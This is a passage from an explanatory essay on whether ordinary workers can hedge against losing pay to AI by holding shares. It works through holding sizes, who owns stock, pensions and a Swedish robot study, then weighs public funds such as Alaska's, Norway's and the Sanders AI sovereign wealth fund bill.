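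High prices lower future returns even if companies do as well as expected. Suppose companies pay out 3% of their share price each year in dividends and buybacks, and the payouts grow 2% a year after inflation. Shareholders earn about 5% a year. If the price rises by half and the payouts don't change, the payouts are only 2% of the price and new buyers can expect about 4%. If the price then drifts back to its old level relative to payouts over ten years, their return falls by roughly another 4 percentage points a year, to close to zero.

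Such warnings are a poor guide to when prices will fall. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The S&P 500 doubled in the next three and a half years and then halved. At its lowest point, in October 2002, it was still slightly higher than on the day of the speech. A worker who stays out of the market until prices look reasonable could go without a hedge for a long time.

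### AI in the portfolio and in the career

The economist Tyler Cowen connects this concentration to jobs in *A simple point about diversification* (Marginal Revolution, May 2026). He argues that diversification has become harder because one variable, which he calls AI risk, now affects both people's investments and their human capital. The two exposures may plausibly offset each other in part for a translator, but not for an AI engineer, whose job and index fund both depend on AI doing well.

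Cowen suggests that the equity premium should rise as a result, because people will want safer portfolios and demand a higher return for holding shares. The premium would normally rise through a fall in share prices, which would hurt existing shareholders and help young workers who are still buying. This hadn't happened by November 2026. The Federal Reserve's latest stability report found that the premium was near the low end of its historical range, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*.

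Investors may be paying a premium for AI shares because they see them as a hedge, as in Chen's model, or because they are too optimistic. The evidence does not show which. In the first case, the low return is the cost of the protection, and in the second, a fall in prices would eventually remove the premium. Either way, someone buying an index fund today should expect to earn less than the past return of 6.6% a year.

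Cowen also offers a plan he calls "stupid", which is to buy a lot of Nvidia and, in case that fails, get an MBA and prepare for a consulting career that doesn't involve implementing AI. This reverses the usual advice, because the career is a hedge against losses on the shares. A student could follow the plan by choosing work that would survive an AI bust. A 50-year-old translator has little choice of career left and can more easily change the investments, either by adding bonds if a bust seems the greater danger or by leaving the AI half of the fund alone if displacement does.

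## How large a holding a worker needs, and who has one

An index fund can earn the market's return and still replace very little pay, because the gain depends on how much its owner invested before losing the income. Suppose AI costs a worker $30,000 of pay a year for ten years. Allowing 4% a year for delay, the ten missing payments are worth about $243,000 when the loss begins:

30,000 × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) / 0.04 ≈ 243,000

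To fully hedge a loss of about $243,000, a worker's shares have to gain that much when displacement comes. If the shares triple, each dollar in them gains two, so the worker needs about $122,000 of shares beforehand. If the shares double, the worker needs $243,000, and if they rise by half, $487,000.

Chen's model of a sudden jump in AI gives a rough idea of how much shares might rise. If share prices rose as much as dividends do in that model, AI shares would slightly more than triple and an index fund would rise by half, so the worker would need a little less than $122,000 in AI shares or $487,000 in an index fund. The smaller sum is enough only if the worker picks the right AI companies and buys before other investors bid up their shares.

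The table shows how long it would take to build each holding on $60,000 a year, roughly the median pay of full-time employees in the United States. It assumes the savings earn 4% a year after inflation. In recent years Americans have saved about 5% of their after-tax income on average. The 15% column matches Kevin O'Leary's advice to young workers.

| If the shares | Holding needed | Saving 5% of pay | Saving 10% | Saving 15% |
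|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | $122,000 | 25 years | 15 years | 11 years |
| Double | $243,000 | 37 years | 25 years | 19 years |
| Rise by half | $487,000 | 51 years | 37 years | 29 years |

Someone who began putting 10% of their pay into shares when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 would have about $25,000 by the end of 2026. If those shares then doubled in value, the gain would cover a tenth of the loss from displacement.

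Smaller losses are much easier to cover. A worker who loses $10,000 a year for three years and then finds an equally good job needs a gain of about $28,000. Saving 10% of pay for just over four years would build a holding large enough to cover this loss if it doubled in value.

These sums assume the worker spends only the gain on the shares. A worker who also spends the original investment needs $81,000, $122,000 or $162,000 instead. But the original investment is savings rather than a hedge, and most people have set it aside for something else, usually retirement.

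### Who owns shares

The best US figures come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve conducts every three years. In 2025 the median family had a net worth of $215,900, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). Net worth includes the family's home, so the median family would have less than $243,000 even if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. The mean was much higher, at $1,241,500, because a small number of very rich families pull it up.

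*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families owned shares in 2025, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% owned shares of individual companies directly. The median direct holding was $30,000 and the mean was $524,300, so most of the money is in a few very large portfolios.

Most families who own shares hold them through funds and retirement accounts, and the median holding, including shares held directly, was $52,000 in 2022, according to an investing guide on the website of the radio station KBEW 98 Country. Beren (2026) reports in *58% of Americans Own Stocks* that the median among share-owning families in the bottom half was $12,600 that year. The table compares these holdings with the example.

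| Family | Shares | Gain if they double, in months of lost pay | Part of the $243,000 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families without shares (44% of all families in 2025) | $0 | 0 | 0% |
| Median owner in the bottom half, 2022 | $12,600 | 5 | 5% |
| Median direct owner, 2025 (direct holdings only) | $30,000 | 12 | 12% |
| Median owner, all kinds of holding, 2022 | $52,000 | 21 | 21% |

The 2022 figures are probably too low now, since a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained about 43% from January 2022 to the end of 2025. If the $52,000 had grown as fast, it would be about $74,000, and doubling it would cover 31% of the loss.

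The richest tenth of Americans own 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts, according to Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (2026). The bottom half by wealth held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. That leaves about 11% for the 40% of households in between, which held 17.2% in 1989, according to FRED. If AI raised the value of these shares by $100, about $88 would go to the richest tenth and about $1 to the bottom half. Shares in retirement accounts are more widely owned, but the richest 1% still own more than half of Americans' share wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

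Shares made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). This average mostly describes wealthy families, who depend least on wages, so it is weak evidence that Americans in general are better hedged than before. The higher share also means that these families would lose more in a crash.

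Recent pay rises have not closed the wealth gap. Median family income rose 7% after inflation between the 2022 and 2025 surveys, with incomes rising for lower-income families and falling for higher-income ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). Yet the median net worth of the fifth of families with the lowest incomes fell 6%. FitzGerald's *The Most Shocking Line in the Fed's New Wealth Report* (2026) reports a 55% fall for families without a high-school diploma. In 2022, 66% of White families owned shares, compared with 39% of Black families and 28% of Hispanic families, according to the Pew Research Center.

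Differences in holdings between occupations mostly follow pay and the type of employer. Managers and professionals are more likely than shop or care workers to have a retirement plan at work, and freelancers have to arrange their own. Households that owned mutual funds had a median income of $125,000, about twice the median full-time wage, according to the Investment Company Institute's *ICI Report Shows Mutual Funds Key Driver of Expanding Pool* (2025). Because AI affects many well-paid office jobs, some of the people it threatens are better able to hedge than factory workers were when robots arrived. An experienced programmer may have a large retirement account, while a freelance translator may have no employer plan and, in most countries, no unemployment insurance.

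Europeans own fewer shares than Americans. In the euro area, about one household in ten owned listed shares directly in 2021, according to the European Central Bank's household survey. Workplace pension funds in the Netherlands also hold large investments for most employees, but pensions add little in Germany or Italy, which pay most of them out of current workers' contributions. State benefits replace more of a lost wage in much of Europe than in the United States, so a European worker may need a smaller hedge in the first year or so. These benefits fall or stop long before ten years, however.

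### Shares inside pensions

Many American workers are exposed to AI through a pension fund without having chosen to be. Randazzo estimates in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that US public pension plans, which cover teachers, police officers and other state and local employees, had at least 8% to 10% of their assets ($500 billion to $600 billion) in about 50 listed AI-related companies in spring 2026. The estimate comes from filings by the largest plans, which hold about two-thirds of public pension assets and had 8.6% of their own assets in these companies. It is a minimum because it leaves out private investments and shares that outside managers hold for the plans. Staff at Los Angeles County's $94 billion plan, who also counted private holdings, put its exposure between 8% and 19%.

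Public employees gain little from this directly, because most of these plans promise a pension based on salary and years of service. If the plan's AI shares double, the government can pay less into it, but a teacher's pension stays the same. The shares are therefore a hedge for the government. Randazzo points out that displacement could reduce tax revenue just when plans need contributions, and a gain on AI shares would offset some of that loss. A teacher who loses the job at 40 stops building up a pension and usually can't collect what they have earned until around retirement age.

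Workers with a 401(k), the most common type of retirement account at American companies, do receive the gains themselves. But they usually pay a 10% penalty as well as income tax on money they withdraw before age 59½. After the penalty and income tax at 12%, a $20,000 withdrawal leaves $15,600. Workers who leave their employer at 55 or later can withdraw from that employer's plan without the penalty.

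Angelo Calvello, a columnist for the magazine Institutional Investor and a trustee of a police pension fund, objects to workers' pension money financing AI at all. He asked the investment chief of a union pension fund whether the chief had decided against investing in funds that back start-ups such as Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. After hearing Calvello's argument, the investment chief said, "We're slitting our workers' throats with their own capital." Calvello argues that trustees have a duty to current and future members as well as to retirees, and that displacement also weakens the fund because fewer members pay into it.

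The same investment makes sense as a hedge, however, because a fund that owns part of the company replacing its members gains when they lose. If the fund refuses to invest and the displacement happens anyway, its members have no gain to offset their loss. One fund's refusal is unlikely to slow AI much, since private investors put $65 billion into Anthropic alone in May 2026. If many funds refused together, start-ups could find it somewhat harder to raise money, though other investors would probably replace most of what the funds withheld.

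Calvello's case is stronger when one considers which members receive the gain. Where pensions are fixed, a gain on AI start-ups mainly makes the benefits of retirees and long-serving members more secure. A 25-year-old who loses a job to AI after two years may not have earned any right to a pension.

### What Swedish workers did when robots arrived

Gomes, Jansson and Karabulut (2024) found in *Do Robots Increase Wealth Dispersion?* that Swedish households moved their savings out of shares when robots made their jobs less secure, which is the opposite of what the hedging advice recommends.

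Jansson and Karabulut (2019) describe the method in an earlier version of the paper. They used official records of people's jobs, earnings and individual investments from 1999 to 2007, and kept about 30,000 working-age households whose main earner worked in an industry that used robots. They calculated how many robots each industry had added per thousand workers. The average was 2.7, and the figure for rubber, plastics and chemicals was 11.5.

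A simple comparison of industries could mislead, because companies might buy robots when their industry is in trouble, and that trouble could also change how their workers invest. The researchers therefore predicted the growth of robots in Swedish industries from their growth in the same industries in eleven other Western European countries, which isolates the part that came from better robots becoming available everywhere. They also accounted for competition from Chinese imports.

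An extra 3.3 robots per thousand workers (one standard deviation) raised the probability that a household would sell all its shares and share funds by 11.4%, for example from 20% to about 22%. The same increase moved households down the wealth ranking for their age by 2.5 percentiles. Lower pay and lower saving explained only part of this drop.

These households gave up at most 4.3% a year in returns by leaving the stock market, a figure taken from another study of Swedish investors. At 3% a year, $10,000 grows to about $12,700 in eight years, and at 7.3% it grows to about $17,600.

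Jansson and Karabulut found these effects only among less-educated households, according to London Business School's *Do robots increase wealth dispersion?* (2024). They suggest that robots were more likely to make these workers' skills obsolete. If that is right, AI could produce the same reaction among graduates, because it can do more of their work than industrial robots could.

Selling the shares may have been reasonable. Under the portfolio rule, someone whose wage has become riskier should hold fewer shares, unless the shares tend to rise when the wage falls, and Gomes and colleagues treat the households' choices as a sensible response to risk. A Swedish car worker had little reason to expect a share fund to rise because a robot had taken over the welding. But if automation did raise share prices, the workers who lost most would have sold before the gains arrived. Anyone who expects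 threatened workers to hedge by buying shares has to explain why these households sold theirs.

### When the money is needed

Emergency savings have to come before shares, because workers must cover their living costs even when share prices are low. Suppose two workers each have $30,000 and will need $18,000 to live on for six months if they lose their jobs. The first keeps everything in shares, and the second keeps $18,000 in cash and $12,000 in shares. Share prices fall by a third, and then both workers lose their jobs. The first worker's shares are now worth $20,000, and the worker sells $18,000 of them to cover living costs. When prices recover, the remaining $2,000 grows to $3,000. The second worker lives on the cash and keeps all the shares, which recover to $12,000.

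Holding cash reduces the gain if the hedge works. If the shares had doubled before the two workers lost their jobs, the first would have had $42,000 left after six months and the second $24,000. But a worker cannot know whether displacement will come during a boom or a slump, and running out of money for rent does more harm than missing an $18,000 gain.

Financial advisers usually recommend keeping enough cash for three to six months' spending, which is $10,500 to $21,000 for someone who spends $3,500 a month. A worker who saves $6,000 a year would need about two to three and a half years to save this before buying any shares as a hedge. Many people have saved less than this. About 63% of US adults could cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent in October 2025, according to *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026). Only 37% had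 shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account, according to KBEW's guide, so most people would have to hedge with retirement savings, if they had any.

Younger workers have the most future pay to lose and have had the least time to invest. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 55-year-old both earn $60,000, and AI cuts each worker's pay by $30,000 a year until they retire. Both have saved 10% of their pay, earning a 4% return, the younger for eight years and the older for 30.

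| | 30-year-old | 55-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years until retirement | 30 | 10 |
| Value of the lost pay | $519,000 | $243,000 |
| Savings, all in shares | $55,000 | $337,000 |
| Part of the loss covered if the shares double | 11% | 138% |

The example makes the 30-year-old look better off than is likely, since they have probably earned less than $60,000 so far and may have student debt. In 2025, 49% of American adults under 30 lived with a parent, and a separate Federal Reserve survey found that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 had received help with a bill from outside their household in the past year.

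The youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025, while families headed by someone aged 75 or older became the wealthiest age group, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Few people over 75 have a wage to lose, so if AI moves income from wages to shares, much of the gain will go to people who did not need a hedge. An adviser quoted by Fortune said AI could be "actually great" for older investors if it keeps share prices rising. Some of that money will eventually reach younger relatives as gifts or inheritances, but only in families that own a lot of shares, and often long after those relatives have lost a job.

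### Whether a small holding is better than none

Lodolini and Rouhana argue that the gap between people who own assets and people who live on wages will widen unless more people learn to invest and have the chance to do so. On this view, a worker who cannot afford a full hedge should still buy what they can.

There is a good argument for even a small holding. Someone whose pay has halved benefits most from the first few thousand dollars, which might prevent an eviction or pay for a training course. If $5,000 of shares doubles, the gain replaces two months of the lost pay in the example, and the worker can spend the original $5,000 as well. That could be long enough to turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. Some employers also add money to their workers' retirement accounts. A worker who gets 50 cents for every dollar saved has gained 50% before share prices move, so the employer's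 contribution is usually worth taking even if the shares turn out to be a poor hedge.

A small holding can be worse than none if it takes the place of something safer. Someone who owes $2,000 on a credit card at 20% pays $400 a year in interest, while $2,000 of shares returning 5% a year earn $100. Paying off the card is the better investment, and it also lowers the worker's bills after a job loss. For many people with little money, the best first step is to pay off expensive debt and save enough cash for a few months of emergencies, though neither gains value when AI displaces workers.

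New small investors also tend to enter and leave the market at bad times. The proportion of US families who owned individual shares rose from 15.2% in 2019 to 21% in 2022, the largest increase between surveys on record, then fell to 19% in 2025. Beren thinks those who left mostly had small accounts. If so, many of them missed at least part of the market's 43% rise between the start of 2022 and the end of 2025.

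*Has greater stock market participation increased wealth inequality in the US?* found no evidence that wider share ownership among Americans went with lower inequality in net wealth. In the period it covers, small holdings became more common during the boom of the 1990s, and larger ones around the crash that followed. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, reports that the proportion of middle-income households with mutual funds rose from 43% in 2005 to 57% in 2025. A household with only a few hundred dollars in a fund can count towards that increase, but that sum would replace less than a week of the lost pay in the example.

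## Public funds that hold shares for everyone

A government can hold shares on behalf of people who have no savings to invest. It usually does this through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds financial assets for the public. About 100 large funds in 67 countries hold more than $15 trillion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in June 2026 to create a fund that would own half of the largest American AI businesses.

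### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Most of the well-known funds began with something a government could sell. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) traces them from Texas, which put the proceeds of land sales into a fund for schools in the nineteenth century, to Kuwait and Kiribati, which started funds in the 1950s with income from oil and phosphate. A country without such an asset can tax people and buy shares with the money, borrow to buy them, or make companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash.

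Who bears the cost depends on how the government gets the shares. If it buys $100 billion of shares with tax revenue, taxpayers are immediately $100 billion poorer. If it borrows the money instead, at 5%, roughly what the United States paid on ten-year debt in early December 2026, it owes $5 billion a year in interest. Shares that returned 7% in a year would leave it $2 billion ahead, while a 20% fall would leave it $25 billion behind. If it takes $100 billion of new shares from companies, their existing shareholders bear the cost. Zuckerman reports that economists on the left and right have warned that an American fund would mean more debt, because the government already spends more than it collects.

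A fund also needs a rule for spending. A fund that earns 5% a year after inflation can pay out 5% of its value every year without shrinking. The government can send everyone a cheque for the same amount or put the money into its budget.

### Alaska and Norway

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now holds over $89 billion. Nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend since 1982. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

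The fund's value did not fall by two-thirds in those three years. Alaska's legislature decides how much of each year's withdrawal goes to residents and how much pays for public services, so when oil revenue is low, a larger dividend leaves less money for services such as schools. In 2025, paying $1,000 to each of about 740,000 residents would have cost at most $740 million, less than 1% of the fund.

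Alaska's dividend did not detectably change the proportion of residents with a job, although a common worry about such payments is that people will stop working. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before the dividend began. They found that the proportion of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in people's willingness to work. The result covers payments of one or two thousand dollars, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a payment large enough to replace a wage.

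Norway's fund, which began in 1990, has invested petroleum revenue in thousands of foreign companies and now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen by Zuckerman's figures. Norway pays no personal dividend. Instead, the government spends about 3% of the fund in a normal year and more in a slump, under a rule that politicians broadly follow. The 3% is roughly $11,700 per citizen and pays for about a quarter of the state budget.

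A Norwegian translator who loses work to AI therefore gains from the fund through public services and unemployment benefit. The benefit replaces about 62% of previous pay, up to a ceiling, for at most two years. This money reaches people who have lost a job, whereas Alaska's dividend is the same whether or not the recipient has lost one.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make AI companies pay a tax entirely in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50% of each company's equity immediately after payment. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 and hand them over. The company would be worth the same but have twice as many shares, so each existing share would lose half its value.

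The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts, meaning sales before costs, from any of four activities: AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Chip makers and robot makers would pay it as well as developers, even if they were making a loss. The threshold in the bill counts only receipts from AI, although Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026) describes gross receipts as covering money from all sources.

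A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate its AI business from them, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, which now relies on them.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five years, could not own shares in AI companies, and could lose their posts only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court has weakened such protections against dismissal since 2020, so a president might be able to dismiss them anyway.

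The commissioners would cast the fund's votes and fill as many board seats as those votes allow. Their representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the interests of the company and its other owners. Neither the company nor those owners could sue them for doing so.

The Treasury would receive half of every class of share. At Anthropic, it would get a second copy of the single founders' share that carries 50.1% of the votes. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a proposal that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one if all the other votes were cast against it. Many small shareholders in most listed companies don't vote, so the fund would usually win there.

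The bill's text makes a weaker commitment to payouts than its publicity does. Each year Congress could appropriate up to 5% of the fund's average value, minus costs, for direct payments and for needs such as health care, education and housing, but it would not have to. As in Alaska, legislators would decide each year how much people received in cash.

### What $1,030 a year replaces

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since a 5% payout on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 each for about 340 million people.

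The companies would struggle to supply the cash. Sanders told reporters that the payments would come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. But the government's shares would carry the same rights as everyone else's, so a company would have to pay its other owners $1 for every $1 it paid the fund. Total dividends would have to reach $700 billion a year. Based on its IPO valuation, Anthropic would have to pay about $75 billion of that, or 14 times its annualized adjusted profit for the first half of 2026.

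Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the typical dividend yield of technology companies at about a tenth of what Sanders promises. At a yield of 0.5%, each American would get about $103 a year.

The fund could raise the rest by selling shares. Roll Call reports that the bill would forbid this, but the text only prevents a payout from requiring a sale, and does not stop the commissioners from choosing to sell. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year to pay the $1,030, its ownership of the companies would drop from 50% to about 30% within ten years, and its voting power would fall too. Cameron argues that the government therefore can't have both lasting control and the money. It could keep its votes and pay out only the dividends, but at today's yields the payment would be very small.

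Even the full $1,030 a year would cover only 3.4% of the loss for the worker in the previous section, who loses $30,000 a year for ten years. If the fund tripled in value, the payment would cover about a tenth. To pay everyone $30,000 a year at the same 5% rate, the fund would need to hold about $204 trillion.

Each payment is small because the money is shared among everyone. If the same $350 billion were shared among only ten million displaced workers, each would get $35,000, more than the whole yearly loss in the example. But the government would then have to decide who counts as displaced, a difficulty that private insurers and AI Frontiers' proposed public scheme also face.

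The tax would also reduce the value of the shares people already own. Based on Bianco's count of AI companies, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 could lose up to 24%, though probably less, because the tax would not apply to those companies' other businesses. Someone with $52,000 in such a fund, the median holding among American families that owned shares in 2022, could lose up to $12,700. Each person's part of the public fund would be worth about $20,600, though nobody could sell it. A single person would need about $85,000 in an index fund to lose as much as they gained, and most Americans have much less.

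### OpenAI's offer, Trump's stakes and a British plan

In its 2026 policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. In July the Financial Times reported a more specific idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman. He had suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

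OpenAI has not committed to this. A person familiar with the matter described the talks as very preliminary (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026), and Altman soon complained of "a lot of inaccuracies" in the reports (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials*, 2026). Cameron cites a later report that Altman had privately rejected the plan. Altman had also told Sanders that the public should own part of AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake (Munis, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, 2026).

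A 5% stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would pay very little. At their latest valuations, the three companies are together worth about $4.5 trillion, so the stake would be worth about $225 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American $33.

President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes, and told reporters in June that they would make Americans partners in AI and "make 'em rich". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives* reports that Trump had discussed the idea with technology executives for more than a year, and that the plan was for companies to give up the shares voluntarily. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred to put the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in individual accounts.

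The administration already owns parts of other companies. In 2025 it converted a government grant to the chip maker Intel into a stake of about 10%, and by July 2026 that stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The stake cost about $8.9 billion, so the gain is roughly $105 per American. Nobody has received any of that gain, because Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024 and the government has kept the shares. Cameron counts as many as 30 such investments by August 2026, in businesses from steel to computer chips.

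These stakes don't belong to a national fund. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan one, but only Congress can create it, as the Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's article *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Trump told TIME in October 2026 that he might take a share of AI companies, but his administration had published no terms by then.

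Sanders's bill had not advanced either. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists him as the only sponsor, and the last action it records is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders will have to introduce it again unless it passes by 3 January 2027.

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, wants Britain to get shares in companies in return for public help rather than by taxing them. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes expanding the government's Sovereign AI Fund into a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take part of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help private companies make a profit. The best example is electricity, where a company might give up some shares to be connected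 to the grid sooner. Byrne says firms such as Microsoft have been offered connections as late as 2033.

The fund is still a backbencher's proposal. The government could collect no more from companies than its help is worth to them, and a stake in a British data centre would not give the public a share in the American AI developer that rents it. If Britain obtained 5% of £50 billion of data centres and paid out 4% of its holding each year, each resident would get about £1.45 a year. Shares in companies that succeed because of public data or research might be worth far more, but such companies are hard to identify in advance.

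The public supports such funds more than legislatures do. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 US adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc warns that the wording of such questions affects the answers, and respondents may not have considered what the transfer would do to their retirement accounts. Byrne cites a British poll by King's College London in which 65% expected the benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and only 7% expected society to share them fairly.

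### Investment and share prices

The most common objection is that people will invest less if the government takes half of what they build. Economists often reply that a surprise tax on existing shares cannot reduce investment that has already been made. Building an AI company and keeping half of it may also still be worthwhile if AI is as profitable as investors hope.

That reply is hard to apply to the bill, because its tax is not really one-time. A company would owe more shares whenever it issued new ones, including those it gives to staff. Suppose a company worth $1 billion after the tax raises $100 million from new investors. It is now worth $1.1 billion, and the Treasury must own half, or $550 million. The new investors won't accept less than $100 million of shares for their money, so the earlier private owners' stake falls from $500 million to $450 million. AI developers raise money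 constantly, and Anthropic alone has raised more than $180 billion since May.

Companies could avoid the tax by borrowing, since it doesn't apply to debt, but that would add to the borrowing that already worries central banks. The threshold is also a problem, because a company worth $4 billion with sales of $199 million would cost its shareholders $2 billion by selling another $2 million of AI. A tax that rose gradually with size would avoid this, as would one that exempted money raised from new investors.

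Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion once the government owned half of each company and intended to slow AI down. That seems right, though nobody knows how far share prices would fall. If they fell by 30%, the yearly payment would drop from $1,030 to about $720.

Sanders responds to doubts about the companies' profits by saying that Americans can't lose money on shares they get for nothing: "We're not buying it. We're getting it." The government would have no purchase price to lose, but households that had begun to rely on the payment would lose income if AI shares fell, possibly in the same slump in which some of them lost their jobs.

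### The state as owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns AI shares gains when it is lenient with AI companies. If it delayed a new OpenAI model for safety reasons and the delay cut the company's value by a tenth, it would lose about $6 billion with a 5% stake and over $60 billion with half the company. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) also points to the financial incentive to help these companies grow. DeHaven adds that the same government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The Financial Times report on OpenAI's 5% stake came days after Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6, which raises the suspicion that an offer of shares is partly an attempt to win favour.

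By contrast, the commissioners in Sanders's design must put workers and safety ahead of profit. American Action Forum sees a different danger, that politicians would use board seats for their own purposes and companies would compete for the government's favour instead of for customers. It also warns that one owner with the same goals in every boardroom could weaken competition. The bill forbids the commissioners to coordinate competitors and requires them to publish their votes at least every quarter. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the ban on coordination when all the representatives must pursue the same five goals.

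Wilkins and Tucker defend public ownership as a way to give people some say in how a few companies change their work. They point out that governments in Europe and Asia routinely hold stakes in large companies, such as Volkswagen and Renault, partly to keep jobs at home. A worker is better off keeping a job because of a shareholder vote than receiving a dividend after losing it. But the commissioners could only prevent layoffs at AI companies, while most displacement would happen at those companies' customers, such as banks, law firms and call centres.

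Norway avoids most of these conflicts by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, which it does not regulate. But these stakes give it hardly any influence over the companies.

### Workers in other countries

The bill's preamble says that AI is the product of humanity's collective knowledge and that the wealth it creates must benefit humanity, but the payments would go to people in the United States. A Filipino call-centre worker who lost their job to a model trained partly on their own writing would get nothing. Sharing the same $350 billion among 8.2 billion people would give each about $43 a year.

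Other governments can buy AI shares on the open market, as Norway does, so that their citizens don't depend entirely on American generosity. This works best for countries that already have money to invest. Poorer countries would have to borrow at high interest rates or tax people with little to spare, and the Sanders tax would halve the value of any AI shares they had bought. More of them could use Byrne's approach, since any country with cheap electricity, useful data or a large market has something to offer in exchange for shares, though a small country would be bargaining with companies that can easily build elsewhere.

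### The four premises applied to public funds

The table checks whether the premises behind the advice to buy shares hold for each fund. The last column replaces the question of whether a worker can afford a large enough holding, because none of these funds requires people to save.

| Fund | Gains if AI displaces work | Includes companies the public can't buy | Seeks the market's return | Money per person each year |
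|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Partly | Some, through private funds | Yes | $1,000 in 2025 |
| Norway | Partly | Almost none | Yes | About $11,700, through the budget |
| Sanders bill | Probably | Yes, above $200 million in sales | Only if it fits other goals | Up to $1,030 |
| 5% stakes | Probably | Yes, if developers take part | Undecided | About $33 |
| Byrne's fund | Unclear | Possibly | Undecided | Not set |

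Alaska's and Norway's funds own a broad mix of assets, so they would gain from displacement only if companies in general did. A fund that held only AI companies would track the risk more closely but do worse in a bust. If its commissioners slowed displacement, its shares might be worth less while workers kept their wages, which is an acceptable result for a hedge.

A compulsory tax gives the public the broadest access to AI companies because it reaches founders' stakes and unlisted companies. This is why a tax on AI owners protects households in Chen's model and buying listed shares does not. The tax also removes the need to predict which companies will succeed, because the public receives half of a start-up only after it has grown large enough to qualify. With voluntary stakes, the owners who gain most from AI can decline to take part.

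These funds most clearly benefit people who cannot save. A graduate who cannot find a job would receive the same payment as someone who has paid into a pension for 30 years. Only Norway's fund is large enough to replace a substantial part of lost wages, and building it took more than three decades of oil revenue. If the Sanders fund paid out nothing and earned 5% a year after inflation, it would take about 60 years to grow from $20,600 per person to Norway's $390,000.

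## Giving each person a stake of their own

The Sanders fund would hold about $20,600 for each American, but nobody could sell their part of it, vote with it or leave it to a child. A universal equity stake instead gives every member of a population shares, or an account that holds shares, in their own name.

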